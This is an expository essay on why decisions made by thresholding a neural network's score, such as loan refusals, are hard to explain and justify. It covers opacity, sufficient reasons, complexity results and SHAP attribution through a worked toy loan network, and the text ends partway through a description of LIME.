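# Why decisions made by thresholding a neural network's output are hard to explain and to justify

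## What does it mean to decide by threshold?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies often use computer models to make decisions about individual people. The model turns recorded facts about a case into a single number, the score, which is supposed to track something like the chance that a borrower will default or that a patient will fall ill. The organisation then decides according to whether the score falls above or below a fixed cut-off, the threshold. A person can follow a simple model's calculation from the facts to the score, but usually nobody can do this for a neural network, which is a function built out of a large number of small adjustable calculations. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone can explain such a decision to the person it affects, and whether anyone can justify it.

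Lending is the usual example, and the practice is no longer rare there. According to figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), 38% of American mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those, 63% relied on outside products for tasks such as sorting documents, underwriting (judging whether to lend) and risk scoring.

A threshold decision has two steps. The model first computes a score, f(x), from x, the inputs describing one case. The case is then approved if f(x) is at least t, the threshold, and refused otherwise. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, treats this as the normal form, with a learning algorithm returning "typically a threshold of a score". The score need not come from machine learning. One of their examples is the body mass index, weight in kilograms divided by the square of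 height in metres, with a rule that flags anyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. Someone 1.76 m tall who weighs 68 kg scores about 22 and is not flagged. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider the index a poor test for diabetes, partly because it runs high for tall people, but the rule has the same form as those banks use.

Moving the threshold changes decisions without changing the model. In Google's lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a spam filter gives one email a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. With t = 0.5, both count as spam, but with t = 0.95, only the first does. A lender can also use two thresholds, as in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025), where a credit engine approves low-risk applicants, sends moderate-risk ones to review and rejects high-risk ones. Someone has to choose the thresholds, partly on ethical grounds,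 whether a linear formula or a neural network produced the score.

Cen, Siderius and colleagues warn in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores* that many deep neural networks' outputs are treated as probabilities simply because they lie between 0 and 1, with little evidence that they behave like probabilities. Thresholding works even if they don't, because it depends only on whether each score is above or below the threshold. Doubling every score and the threshold leaves every decision unchanged, as does any other rescaling of both that preserves order. A lender could therefore separate good borrowers from bad ones rather well using a number that has no meaning of its own, and an applicant who learned the number would learn very little.

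### Choosing the higher of two scores

Some models score two possible answers separately and select the one with the higher score. This is also a threshold decision, because score a exceeds score b exactly when a − b exceeds 0. The difference is a single score, and 0 is its threshold. Columbia University's *Machine learning lecture slides* (2020) present two-class classifiers in this form, as the sign of a scoring function, such as the probability of a yes minus one half.

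Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can also decide by threshold. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token they compute a score, called a logit, for every token in their vocabulary. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave invented mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and blocked every token except A for approve and B for deny. The model approved an application if A had the higher logit. The gap between the two logits measures how far the model was from giving the other answer.

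Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) did something similar with diabetes in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They described 768 patients to four open models and measured each model's preference for the word HIGH over LOW as log p(HIGH) − log p(LOW), which is positive when HIGH is more likely. Nobody chose zero as the threshold with diabetes in mind, and the error rates reflect that. Given no instruction about which kind of mistake is worse, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 88% of the patients with the diabetes label in the data and 51% of those without it.

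The same two probabilities can give a score between 0 and 1. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) the score for a yes-or-no question is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), which passes one half exactly when Yes is the likelier token. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) has a risk-of-death score of this kind, built from the words NEGATIVE and POSITIVE, together with a caution that the division does not make it a calibrated risk. (With a calibrated score, about one in five of the patients who score 0.2 would die.)

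The parallel has limits. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and that text may have largely determined the answer by the time they reach the final word. The operator can also have the model choose its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. The decision in a case close to the threshold is then something like a coin toss.

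### A loan network small enough to work by hand

Here is a complete neural network for deciding on loans. It has three inputs: income x1 and debt x2, both in units of €10,000, and years in the current job x3. From these it computes two hidden units, intermediate quantities that appear on no application form:

h1 = max(0, x1 − 2·x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x3 + 1)

The max keeps a positive result and turns a negative one into zero. The score is

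z = h1 − 1.5·h2

and the bank approves the loan if z is at least 1.

An applicant with an income of €40,000, a debt of €10,000 and one year in the job has the inputs (4, 1, 1). Then h1 = max(0, 4 − 2) = 2 and h2 = max(0, 1 − 1 + 1) = 1, so z = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. This is below the threshold of 1, so the bank refuses the applicant.

The margin is the distance between a score and the threshold. For this applicant it is 0.5. A second applicant has an income of €20,000, the same debt and a job that began this month, so the input is (2, 1, 0). This gives h1 = 0, h2 = 2 and z = −3, a refusal by a margin of 4. Both applicants get the same letter, and unless the bank chooses to disclose the scores, neither can tell whether they fell just short of the threshold or far below it.

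We can also write the network as a comparison of two scores, h1 for approval and 1.5·h2 + 1 for refusal. For the applicant (4, 1, 1), the approval score is 2 and the refusal score is 2.5, so the network refuses by the same margin of 0.5.

The hidden unit h1 can be read roughly as the amount by which income exceeds twice the debt. The other hidden unit subtracts years in the job from euros of debt, with each year offsetting €10,000, and loan officers have no term for the resulting quantity.

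### Rules, points and weights

Older decision programs could show the grounds for their decisions more directly. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, used rules that people had written, and it could display the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Such programs are called expert systems. One for loans might contain the rule "if debt is at least a quarter of income and the applicant has been in the job for less than two years, refuse". This rule covers the applicant (4, 1, 1), and the bank can print it on the letter. An applicant who thinks the rule is stupid or unfair then knows what to dispute.

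Like the network, a linear points table uses a score and a threshold. Suppose a bank gives 1 point for every €10,000 of income, takes away 2 for every €10,000 of debt, adds 1 for each year in the job, and approves at 4. The applicant (4, 1, 1) gets 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 and misses by a point. Anyone can see that the debt took away two points and would have done so whatever the rest of the form contained. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, has the same additive structure. As *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* explains, it assumes a linear relationship between the inputs and the log-odds of the event.

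In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a lawsuit against a bank whose mortgage algorithm is not given applicants' race but still rejects black applicants who seem as well qualified as the white applicants it accepts. If the algorithm is a decision tree (a branching series of questions), an auditor may discover that it uses past addresses in poor areas, but if it is a complicated neural network, finding out why may prove "nearly impossible". That was a prediction, and researchers have since done a good deal of work to understand how such networks work. But the example identifies the right difference, which has a lot to do with where a network's numbers come from.

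Somebody who writes a rule can usually explain its purpose, but a network's weights, the fixed numbers inside it such as the −2 and the −1.5 above, are set by training. People first choose the inputs, the layout of the network, a set of past cases with known outcomes, and a measure of error, such as the sum of the squared differences between scores and outcomes. A training program then adjusts the weights automatically, starting from random values. It scores the past cases, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats these steps many times.

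One such shift on the loan network could come from an earlier borrower who had the inputs (4, 1, 1) and repaid. If the target score is 2 for borrowers who repaid and 0 for those who defaulted, the network's score of 0.5 is 1.5 too low, a squared error of 2.25. This example keeps the weights inside the hidden units fixed and changes only those in the last line, where h1 has weight 1 and h2 has weight −1.5. Since h1 is 2 for this borrower and h2 is 1, the error responds twice as strongly to the weight on h1. A small step moves that weight from 1 to 1.06 and the other from −1.5 to −1.47, which raises the score to 0.65 and lowers the squared error to about 1.82. The only reason the second weight is now −1.47 is that the change made the error on this borrower smaller. In a finished network, each weight is the sum of an enormous number of such changes.

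Training can therefore leave a model sensitive to things that nobody decided it should use. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 real mortgage applications and gave each to four open language models in two versions, one with the actual neighbourhood and one with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's details were the same in both. Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the applications from majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York in the original version and 34.0% after the swap. Mistral-7B, another of the four models, showed almost no gap. It is hard to believe that the developers of either model ever decided how the make-up of a neighbourhood should affect a mortgage application.

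The loan network is also very small. Written out in full, with a weight for every connection and a constant for every unit, it has 11 adjustable numbers, four of them zero. The network that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues used to win an image-recognition competition in 2012 had 60 million. Gemma-3-12B, which Google trained on 12 trillion tokens, has about 12 billion, arranged in 48 layers. Someone reading one weight a second without a break would need around 380 years to read them all. Networks that score applicants from a table of inputs are normally far smaller, and Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models are not standard as stand-alone credit models and tend to do worse than established methods on tabular data. But a network can be too large for a person to keep in mind without having billions of weights.

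### Opaque to whom?

This condition is usually called opacity, and most philosophers start from a definition that came out of a debate about computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether to trust the result. The process is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. Which elements are relevant depends on the person. For example, one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to count.

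Opacity in this sense is relative to a person. The loan network is opaque to the applicant (4, 1, 1) while the bank keeps the formula secret, but not once the applicant has read it and done the sums. Printing out the weights of Gemma-3-12B would not make that network transparent. It is harder to settle whether a network that large is essentially opaque to humans. Humphreys argues that simulations are essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. That does not show that reproducing them is impossible, and Humphreys allows that new mathematics could remove some of the opacity.

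Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: a firm may keep its method secret, the people affected may lack the technical literacy to read code or statistics, or the method's scale and workings may prevent even people with full access and the right training from understanding it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A court can order disclosure, and an applicant can hire an expert, but neither step helps much if experts can't understand the method either. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* mildly criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself, though Burrell comes close in remarking that people who receive an algorithm's decision rarely have any concrete sense of how or why it was reached.

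Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, instead distinguishes kinds of opacity by who lacks the relevant knowledge. Under shallow opacity, only the person affected lacks it. The bank tells a loan applicant that "the system has decided", although it could find out the reasons if it wanted to, so the obstacle is a matter of power. Under standard opacity, the familiar "black box", the experts don't know the reasons either, and further research may not change that. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, had already described machine learning as typically opaque in this way, with experts unable to tell how the system found a pattern or even what the pattern is. Deep opacity is a different problem, which concerns the information in a dataset. Nobody can know what future methods, or a combination with other data, might reveal about the people in it, so nobody can promise that it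 is anonymous. This is a serious problem for privacy, but a refused loan ordinarily involves shallow or standard opacity.

A bank that declines to disclose its model may also be unable to explain it, and people outside the bank cannot distinguish refusal from inability.

Müller thinks the worry about opacity comes from the human practice of giving reasons, since an applicant who asks "why?" wants more than a cause. He therefore favours Durán and Formanek's rewording of Humphreys' definition, in which the steps of the justification are what is opaque. But if a decision is opaque to people only when they cannot survey its justification, then opacity and missing justification are linked by definition, and that link is what is in dispute. Humphreys' version leaves the question open. Explaining the refusal of the applicant (4, 1, 1) means saying what produced it, namely a score of 0.5, a threshold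 of 1, and the arithmetic in between. Justifying it means giving grounds for thinking that the refusal, or the bank's use of this network at all, is right. Whether anyone can do that without the explanation is a moral question.

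## Why does a neural network's calculation not yield reasons?

The two lines of arithmetic behind the refusal of the applicant (4, 1, 1) are a complete and faithful explanation, but few people would call them a reason. A person who gives a reason for a refusal picks out a few facts about the applicant and implies that the same facts would count the same way for other people, as in "your debts are too high for your income". A neural network's calculation often contains nothing like this. There are several causes, some of which also affect simple points tables.

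### Four formulas in one network

A hidden unit in the loan network is on if its value is positive and off if the max has turned it into zero. As long as no unit switches, the network is an ordinary linear formula. With both units on, the score works out as

z = (x1 − 2·x2) − 1.5·(x2 − x3 + 1) = x1 − 3.5·x2 + 1.5·x3 − 1.5

With h2 off, the second bracket disappears. That leaves z = x1 − 2·x2, and years in the job no longer count at all. Two units can be on or off in four combinations, so the network contains four formulas:

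| Units on | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | x1 − 3.5·x2 + 1.5·x3 − 1.5 | (4, 1, 1) scores 0.5 |
| h1 only | x1 − 2·x2 | (4, 1, 3) scores 2 |
| h2 only | −1.5·x2 + 1.5·x3 − 1.5 | (1, 1, 0) scores −3 |
| neither | 0 | (2, 2, 4) scores 0 |

So an extra €10,000 of debt lowers an applicant's score by 3.5, 2, 1.5 or 0 points, depending on the rest of the form, or by an amount in between if a unit switches on or off partway through the increase. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one input depends on the values of others. In the linear points table, an extra €10,000 of debt lowered every applicant's score by 2 points.

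Every applicant falls under exactly one of the four formulas, and the bank could print that formula on the letter. This would be quite informative for the applicant (4, 1, 1). Everyone under the formula starts at −1.5, and this applicant's income adds 4, the debt subtracts 3.5 and the year in the job adds 1.5. But the formula holds only until a unit switches, and it doesn't show when that will happen.

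Take the applicant (1, 1, 0), who has an income of €10,000, the same amount of debt and a new job. With an income of €60,000, the same applicant would score 4 − 3 = 1 and get the loan. But the third formula, which applies to the original applicant, doesn't include income, so a reader would wrongly conclude that income makes no difference. More time in the job alone would never be enough, because h2 switches off after two years and the score then stays at 0. Yet the formula implies that the score would reach 1 after two years and eight months.

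A network with n hidden units has at most 2^n on/off patterns, which is more than a billion for 30 units. The true number can be much smaller. In a network with three inputs and a single layer of 30 units, each unit switches on or off at a flat plane in the space of possible applicants, and 30 planes can divide three-dimensional space into at most 4,526 regions. With 30 inputs, the limit is again more than a billion, and even a list of 4,526 patterns is too long for anyone to read in practice.

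### Quantities nobody has named

The network might still be explainable through its hidden units, as a doctor explains a risk through blood pressure, if each unit stood for something recognisable. The unit h1 more or less does. But h2 has the value 1 both for someone with no debt who started work this month and for someone with €30,000 of debt and three years in the job. No loan officer would put these two people in one category, but training can produce such a unit because it does not favour categories that people have names for.

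Networks with different hidden units can make the same decisions. For all applicants, h1 equals x1 − 2·x2 + max(0, 2·x2 − x1). A bank could therefore replace h1 with a unit that measures how far twice the debt exceeds the income, feed income and debt directly into the last line as well, and give everyone the same score as before. An explanation in terms of "the amount by which your income exceeds twice your debt" would describe how the old network calculates the score, but not how the new one does.

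Large networks are harder to interpret because they store more concepts than they have units, which researchers call superposition. They represent each concept with a combination of units instead of a single unit.

Suppose a network uses two hidden quantities, p and q, which can be negative, to record three facts about an applicant: self-employment, a recent house move and a guarantor. The network adds (1, 0) to the pair (p, q) for self-employment, (−0.5, 0.87) for a move and (−0.5, −0.87) for a guarantor. Drawn as arrows on a plane, these three pairs point as far away from each other as possible. To test for one of the facts, a later unit multiplies p by the first number in that fact's pair and q by the second, then adds the results. A self-employed applicant who has not moved and has no guarantor gets 1 on the test for self-employment and −0.5 on each of the other two. Taking the maximum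 of each result and zero then turns the negative results into zero.

So two numbers represent three facts. But p changes with all three facts, and a house move changes both p and q, so neither number corresponds to a reason that a bank could give in a letter. The scheme also fails when all three facts apply to an applicant, because the arrows cancel out and p and q are both 0, as if none of the facts were true. If such applicants are rare, this mistake barely raises the network's overall error, so training does little to correct it.

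*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, discusses superposition together with polysemanticity, in which a single unit responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have had some success separating the concepts that share a unit, but inspecting the units themselves does not reveal the reasons for a decision about an applicant.

### What the threshold throws away

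Even a score with clear components loses most of its information in the last step, when the bank compares it with 1 and keeps only whether it is above or below. This is why a miss by 0.5 and a miss by 4 led to the same letter.

Close to the threshold, people who are practically identical get different decisions. An applicant with €10,000 of debt and one year in the job needs an income of €45,000 to get the loan. At €44,999, the network's score is 0.9999 and the bank refuses. Any objection to this applicant also applies to an otherwise identical applicant who earns a euro more. Every rule with a threshold has this feature, including a points table or a minimum age.

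The threshold also turns many small contributions into one decision, and often no single contribution settles it. Suppose a bank asks 30 yes-or-no questions, gives one point for each yes and approves applicants who score at least 16. An applicant with ten points has answered no 20 times, but none of those answers made the difference, since one more yes would only have raised the score to 11. For an applicant with 15 points, each of the 15 noes made the difference, and the bank has no grounds for blaming one more than the rest. This model is simple enough to calculate by hand, but its decisions still don't come with short reasons, so a bank that replaces its neural network with a points table has not solved the whole problem.

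### Facts that settle the verdict

Computer scientists have a precise notion, the sufficient reason, that comes close to a reason in the ordinary sense. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets a machine decide which papers to accept. The editor could tell a rejected author that the paper had more than ten pages and a font size below 11 points, and that the system would have rejected it whatever else it contained. Page count and font size are then a sufficient reason for the rejection, because their values determine the decision whatever values the other inputs take. In general, a set S of inputs is a sufficient reason for the decision on a case x if the model makes the same decision on every case that agrees with x on all the inputs in S.

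The complete form is always a sufficient reason, though a useless one, so the interesting sets are the small ones. For the applicant (4, 1, 1), no single input and no pair is enough if the others can vary widely:

- With income 4 and debt 1 fixed, a second year in the job raises the score to 2.
- With income 4 and one year in the job fixed, paying off the debt raises it to 4.
- With debt 1 and one year in the job fixed, an income of 5 raises it to 1.5.

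Each of these changes leads to approval, so no pair of inputs is sufficient for this refusal. It follows that no single input is sufficient either, and the only sufficient reason is the whole form.

The bank can give a good reason for refusing an applicant with an income of €40,000 and a debt of €50,000. Here h1 = max(0, 4 − 10) = 0, and since h2 can only lower the score, z is never above 0. The bank can therefore truthfully write that, with this income and debt, no length of service would have been enough. A network's calculation thus yields good reasons in some cases but not in others.

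It also depends on how far the other inputs may vary. Somebody has to choose that range, and depending on the choice, the same refusal can rest on three facts, one fact or none. If each free input for the applicant (4, 1, 1) may move by at most 0.1, which means €1,000 of income or debt, or about five weeks in the job, the score can reach 1.1, so at least one input must stay fixed to guarantee the refusal. Fixing the debt alone keeps the score at or below 0.75, and fixing the time in the job alone keeps it at or below 0.95, so each is a sufficient reason by itself. Income is not, because the score can still reach 1 when only income is fixed. If the inputs may move by only 0.05, the score never gets above 0.8, so the smallest sufficient reason is the empty set.

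How far the free inputs may vary matters just as much on real data. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) computed sufficient reasons, by a somewhat stricter standard, for a network that diagnoses heart disease from 13 inputs. When the free continuous inputs could move only slightly, the reasons contained about four inputs on average. When they could take any value in the training data's range, the average was eight, which does little to narrow down the 13 inputs.

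There can also be too many reasons. At the bank with the 30 questions, any 15 noes guarantee a refusal, because they leave at most 15 points. The applicant who answered no 20 times therefore has 15,504 sufficient reasons of the smallest size, and nothing in the model makes one of them better than another.

### Why the search explodes

With three inputs there are only eight sets to try, but with 30 there are 2^30, about a billion, and for each set someone has to check that no combination of the free inputs changes the verdict. If all the inputs are yes-or-no facts, each one is either fixed, free and set to yes, or free and set to no, so trying everything takes 3^30 runs of the model, or about 206 trillion. At a million runs per second, this would take six and a half years for one applicant, and each further input would triple the time.

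There are cleverer methods than trying everything, but Barceló and colleagues proved that they can help only so much. The networks in their proofs have the same form as the loan network, with a max in every hidden unit and a threshold at the end, except that all inputs are yes-or-no facts. They compared these networks with decision trees and with linear models of the points-table kind on four tasks. "Fast" in the table means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem:

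| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the smallest change that reverses the verdict | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Count the ways of completing a partly filled form that lead to approval | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

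NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Nobody knows a fast method for solving any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Their counterparts, coNP-complete problems, require ruling out every counterexample. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network's verdict combines both difficulties, because one has to find a set of inputs and rule out that any values of the other inputs would change the verdict. This problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Counting problems in #P are probably harder still.

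The results for trees show why the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of how well people understand these models. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree's output is NP-complete, but anyone can find some sufficient reason by reading the questions on the applicant's path through the tree. A network has no such path, and even checking a proposed reason is hard. That difficulty, shown in the table's first row, seems more damaging to networks than the one in the second. Barceló and colleagues don't present computational difficulty as the right definition of interpretability.

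### Interaction is to blame

For a linear model, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find because the inputs have a fixed order of importance. An algorithm can sort the inputs by how much each could change the score, then fix them in that order, starting with the most important, until the rest cannot reverse the decision. This method fails for a neural network because the importance of one input depends on the values of others.

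A network whose inputs don't interact is easy to explain, as we would expect if interaction causes the difficulty. A neural additive model is such a network. It passes each input through a separate small network and adds up the outputs, so an input can affect the score in a complicated way but never changes the effect of another input. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, compute the furthest that a permitted change to each input could push the score towards the threshold. They sort the inputs by this amount and, starting with the smallest, let as many vary as the margin between the score and the threshold allows. If the margin is 1 and the amounts are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the first three inputs can all vary, because their amounts add up to only 0.7. The fourth input alone is then the smallest sufficient reason for the decision. After the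 sorting, the number of computationally demanding checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

The calculation is worth doing even though people can inspect such a model directly by looking at a curve for each input's contribution. One of the paper's examples comes from HELOC, a data set on home equity credit from the scoring company FICO. In that example, small changes in either of two inputs can reverse the positive outcome, but someone who looked at the curves might conclude that a third input settles it by itself.

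Refaeli and colleagues then allowed limited interaction, with each component depending on several inputs, up to a fixed number. They proved that even this makes finding the smallest sufficient reason Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks. The loan network has this structure, because h1 combines income with debt, and h2 combines debt with time in the job, so the two units share an input. If the overlaps between components link the inputs only into small, separate groups, the fast method works again within each group.

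On the HELOC data, with 22 inputs and small permitted changes, this method found sufficient reasons that contained between four and five inputs on average, in about 12 minutes per case. The usual alternative, which starts from the complete form and drops one input at a time for as long as the rest still suffices, took 50 minutes and ended with 12 inputs. Its result also depends on the order in which it tries to drop the inputs, so the reason in the bank's letter would depend on the order of the boxes on the form. For the applicant (4, 1, 1), with changes of up to 0.1, trying to drop the debt first leaves the time in the job as the reason, while trying to drop the time in the job first leaves the debt.

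### Would a rougher reason do?

An applicant might accept a reason that is nearly the smallest, or one that nearly always holds. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) allow for both in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. They count a set of inputs as a reason if fixing those inputs preserves the verdict with at least a chosen probability, say 95%, when the other inputs vary as they do in a data set. They proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a reason for a single decision of a neural network that is within a given multiple of the smallest size, however large the multiple.

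Reasons are hard to find partly because adding a fact to a reason can make it worse. Suppose an applicant needs at least two yeses on three questions, each equally likely to get a yes or a no, but answers yes to only one. With no answers fixed, the chance of refusal is 50%. Fixing one of the noes raises it to 75%, but fixing the yes lowers it to 25%, because the yes counts in the applicant's favour. A search that adds or removes one fact at a time can therefore go wrong.

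This effect disappears when averaged over all the cases in a data set, and fixing more inputs never makes the average worse. Bassan, Huang and Katz use this to show that, for a fixed data set, fast methods exist for finding an averaged reason from which no input can be dropped, even for neural networks. The result would help a regulator who wants to know which inputs a model relies on in general, but it doesn't help much with the letter to the applicant (4, 1, 1), since an input can be important on average and have nothing to do with this refusal.

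All these hardness results concern the worst case. Under the usual assumptions, no method is fast for every network and every applicant as the number of inputs grows, but a given bank may still have no trouble with a given applicant. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case among the limitations of their work. The running times that Refaeli and colleagues report suggest that most cases are quick to solve and a few take very long. On a dataset about Californian house prices, one of their algorithms took under eight seconds in the median case but 72 seconds on average. A bank therefore cannot promise every applicant the shortest sufficient reason before it has seen how hard that applicant's case is.

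### How short can a complete explanation be?

A bank could publish a complete explanation of its model instead of looking for reasons one decision at a time. The list of weights is such an explanation, but nobody could read it for a large model, so a useful explanation has to be far shorter.

According to a theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. The theorem measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. This makes the result nearly true by definition, because an error-free explanation with a shorter program would itself be a shorter program for the model. The theorem still allows very good explanations. A simpler explanation may be wrong about only one applicant in a million, and a perfect one can be much shorter than the list of weights,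 because the shortest program that behaves like the model can be too. For example, a network with a billion weights that had learned only the linear points table would have a perfect explanation one line long.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more informative theorem, which takes the model's performance into account. They conclude that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. An explanation is completely faithful in their sense if a computer can work out from it, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability that the model gives to each possible output. Interpretability is hard to define, so they use the fact that an interpretable explanation must at least be short. With lengths in bits and logarithms to base 2, the theorem is

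E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L·|e| + 2·log(L·|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

Here E is the average over cases, X is the input and Y is the correct output. Q(Y|X) is the probability the model gives the correct output, so the first term is small for a good model. The explanation e of the model's behaviour on X has |e| characters of at most L bits each. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model or the case. In words, the model's average log loss plus the average length of the explanation must be at least about as large as the average complexity of the correct outputs.

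The proof uses the explanation as part of a program. A completely faithful explanation is enough to compute the model's probabilities for all outputs. A standard coding method then gives likely outputs short codes and unlikely ones long codes, so the correct output Y gets a code of about −log Q(Y|X) bits. The explanation, this code and a fixed decoding routine together form a program that produces Y from X. Its length must be at least C(Y|X), the length of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

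Suppose the right answer to a question is a text with a complexity of 10,000 bits, and the model gives it a probability of 2^−2000. The surprise is 2,000 bits, so a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to this question needs about 8,000 bits, give or take the constant. At 7 bits per character, that is about 1,100 characters, or less than a page. The bound can never be much larger than the length of the answer, because a program can always just contain the answer.

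A loan decision is a single yes or no, so its complexity is at most a small constant and the inequality no longer rules anything out. Even "The model refuses this applicant with certainty" counts as a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense, although it is the statement that made the applicant ask why. The theorem has consequences for lending only if one wants an account of everything the model does. For example, X could be 100,000 applications taken together and Y their outcomes. If repayment depends on the applications in an irregular way that no short program captures, a model that predicts it well cannot have a short and complete explanation.

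Repayment may not be like that. Suzuki and Wang see little hope of computing the complexity term in practice. They only hypothesize that real environments are complex, citing as support that nobody generated good text before large language models. Their advice that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete therefore rests partly on a quantity that nobody can measure. The theorem also doesn't cover explanations that are almost completely faithful, and it ignores computing time, so a short explanation might still take centuries to apply.

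Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only those parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the purpose at hand, which their theorem allows. One such partial explanation of the loan network is that the bank refuses everyone whose income is less than twice their debt plus €10,000, however long they have been in the job. This explanation is short, has no exceptions and accounts for the refusals of (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). It does not cover the applicant (4, 1, 1), whose income is twice their debt plus €20,000.

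## What do standard explanation methods tell a person who was refused?

The applicant (4, 1, 1) scored 0.5, needed 1, and still has no short reason for the refusal. Most explanation software does not compute sufficient reasons. The three standard methods do something easier: Shapley attribution divides the score among the inputs, a local surrogate model replaces the network with a simple formula for cases close to the applicant's, and a counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to approval. They work on any model because they only have to run it on chosen inputs. All three give correct answers on the loan network, but to narrower questions than "why was I refused?", and the bank usually chooses the question.

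### Dividing up the score

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work among the members of a team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on it to create an explanation method called SHAP. In its simplest form, someone first picks a comparison applicant. The method starts from that applicant's form and replaces the entries one at a time with those of the refused applicant, recording how much the score changes at each step. It does this in every possible order, and each input's share is its average change. As a formula, the share of input i is

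φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs other than i, and n is the number of inputs. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the comparison applicant's. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Here are the shares for the applicant (4, 1, 1) against four different approved applicants:

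| Comparison applicant | Their score | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 3) | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| (4, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| (6, 1, 1) | 2.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 0, 3) | 5 | −1 | −2.75 | −0.75 |

When the comparison is with (5, 1, 3), the refused applicant's lower income reduces h1 from 3 to 2, which lowers the score by 1 point, and the shorter time in the job raises h2 from 0 to 1, which lowers the score by 1.5. Debt contributes 0 because both applicants owe €10,000. When the comparison is with (4, 0, 1), only debt differs, so it accounts for the whole difference in score.

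The order of the replacements matters for (5, 0, 3). If there is no debt, h2 is 0 after either one or three years in the job, so the shorter time doesn't change the score. With €10,000 of debt, the shorter time lowers the score by 1.5 points. Debt comes before time in the job in half of the orders, so the average effect of the shorter time is −0.75 points.

In every row, the contributions add up to the exact difference between the two scores. But the factor that counts most against the applicant is time in the job in one row, income in another and debt in the other two, so a bank that would rather not mention debt only needs to pick a comparison that puts another factor first.

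SHAP usually compares the applicant with each entry in a data set and averages the results. If the data set consisted of (5, 1, 3) and (4, 0, 1), income would get −0.5, debt −1.75 and time in the job −0.75. Someone still has to decide whether the data set should contain approved applicants, all applicants or the general population.

Lundberg and Lee support the method with a uniqueness theorem. It applies to explanations that give each input a share of the score and add the shares up, and it requires three properties. The shares must account for the whole score. An input that is missing from the case must get no share. If the model changes so that an input's contribution rises or stays the same, whatever the other inputs are, that input's share must not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties. However, the theorem assumes that a way of filling in absent inputs has already been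 chosen, so it gives no reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

Lundberg and Lee handle an absent input by averaging the model's output over cases that fit the known inputs, but a common shortcut treats the inputs as independent. The program then runs the model on combinations that may not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the job, and the resulting scores affect how much of a real applicant's score is attributed to each input.

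### A simple formula for the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known surrogate method, LIME. It generates random variations of the case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the variations that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear formula to these results and presents the formula's weights as the explanation. Of all the permitted formulas g, it looks for the one that minimises

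L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

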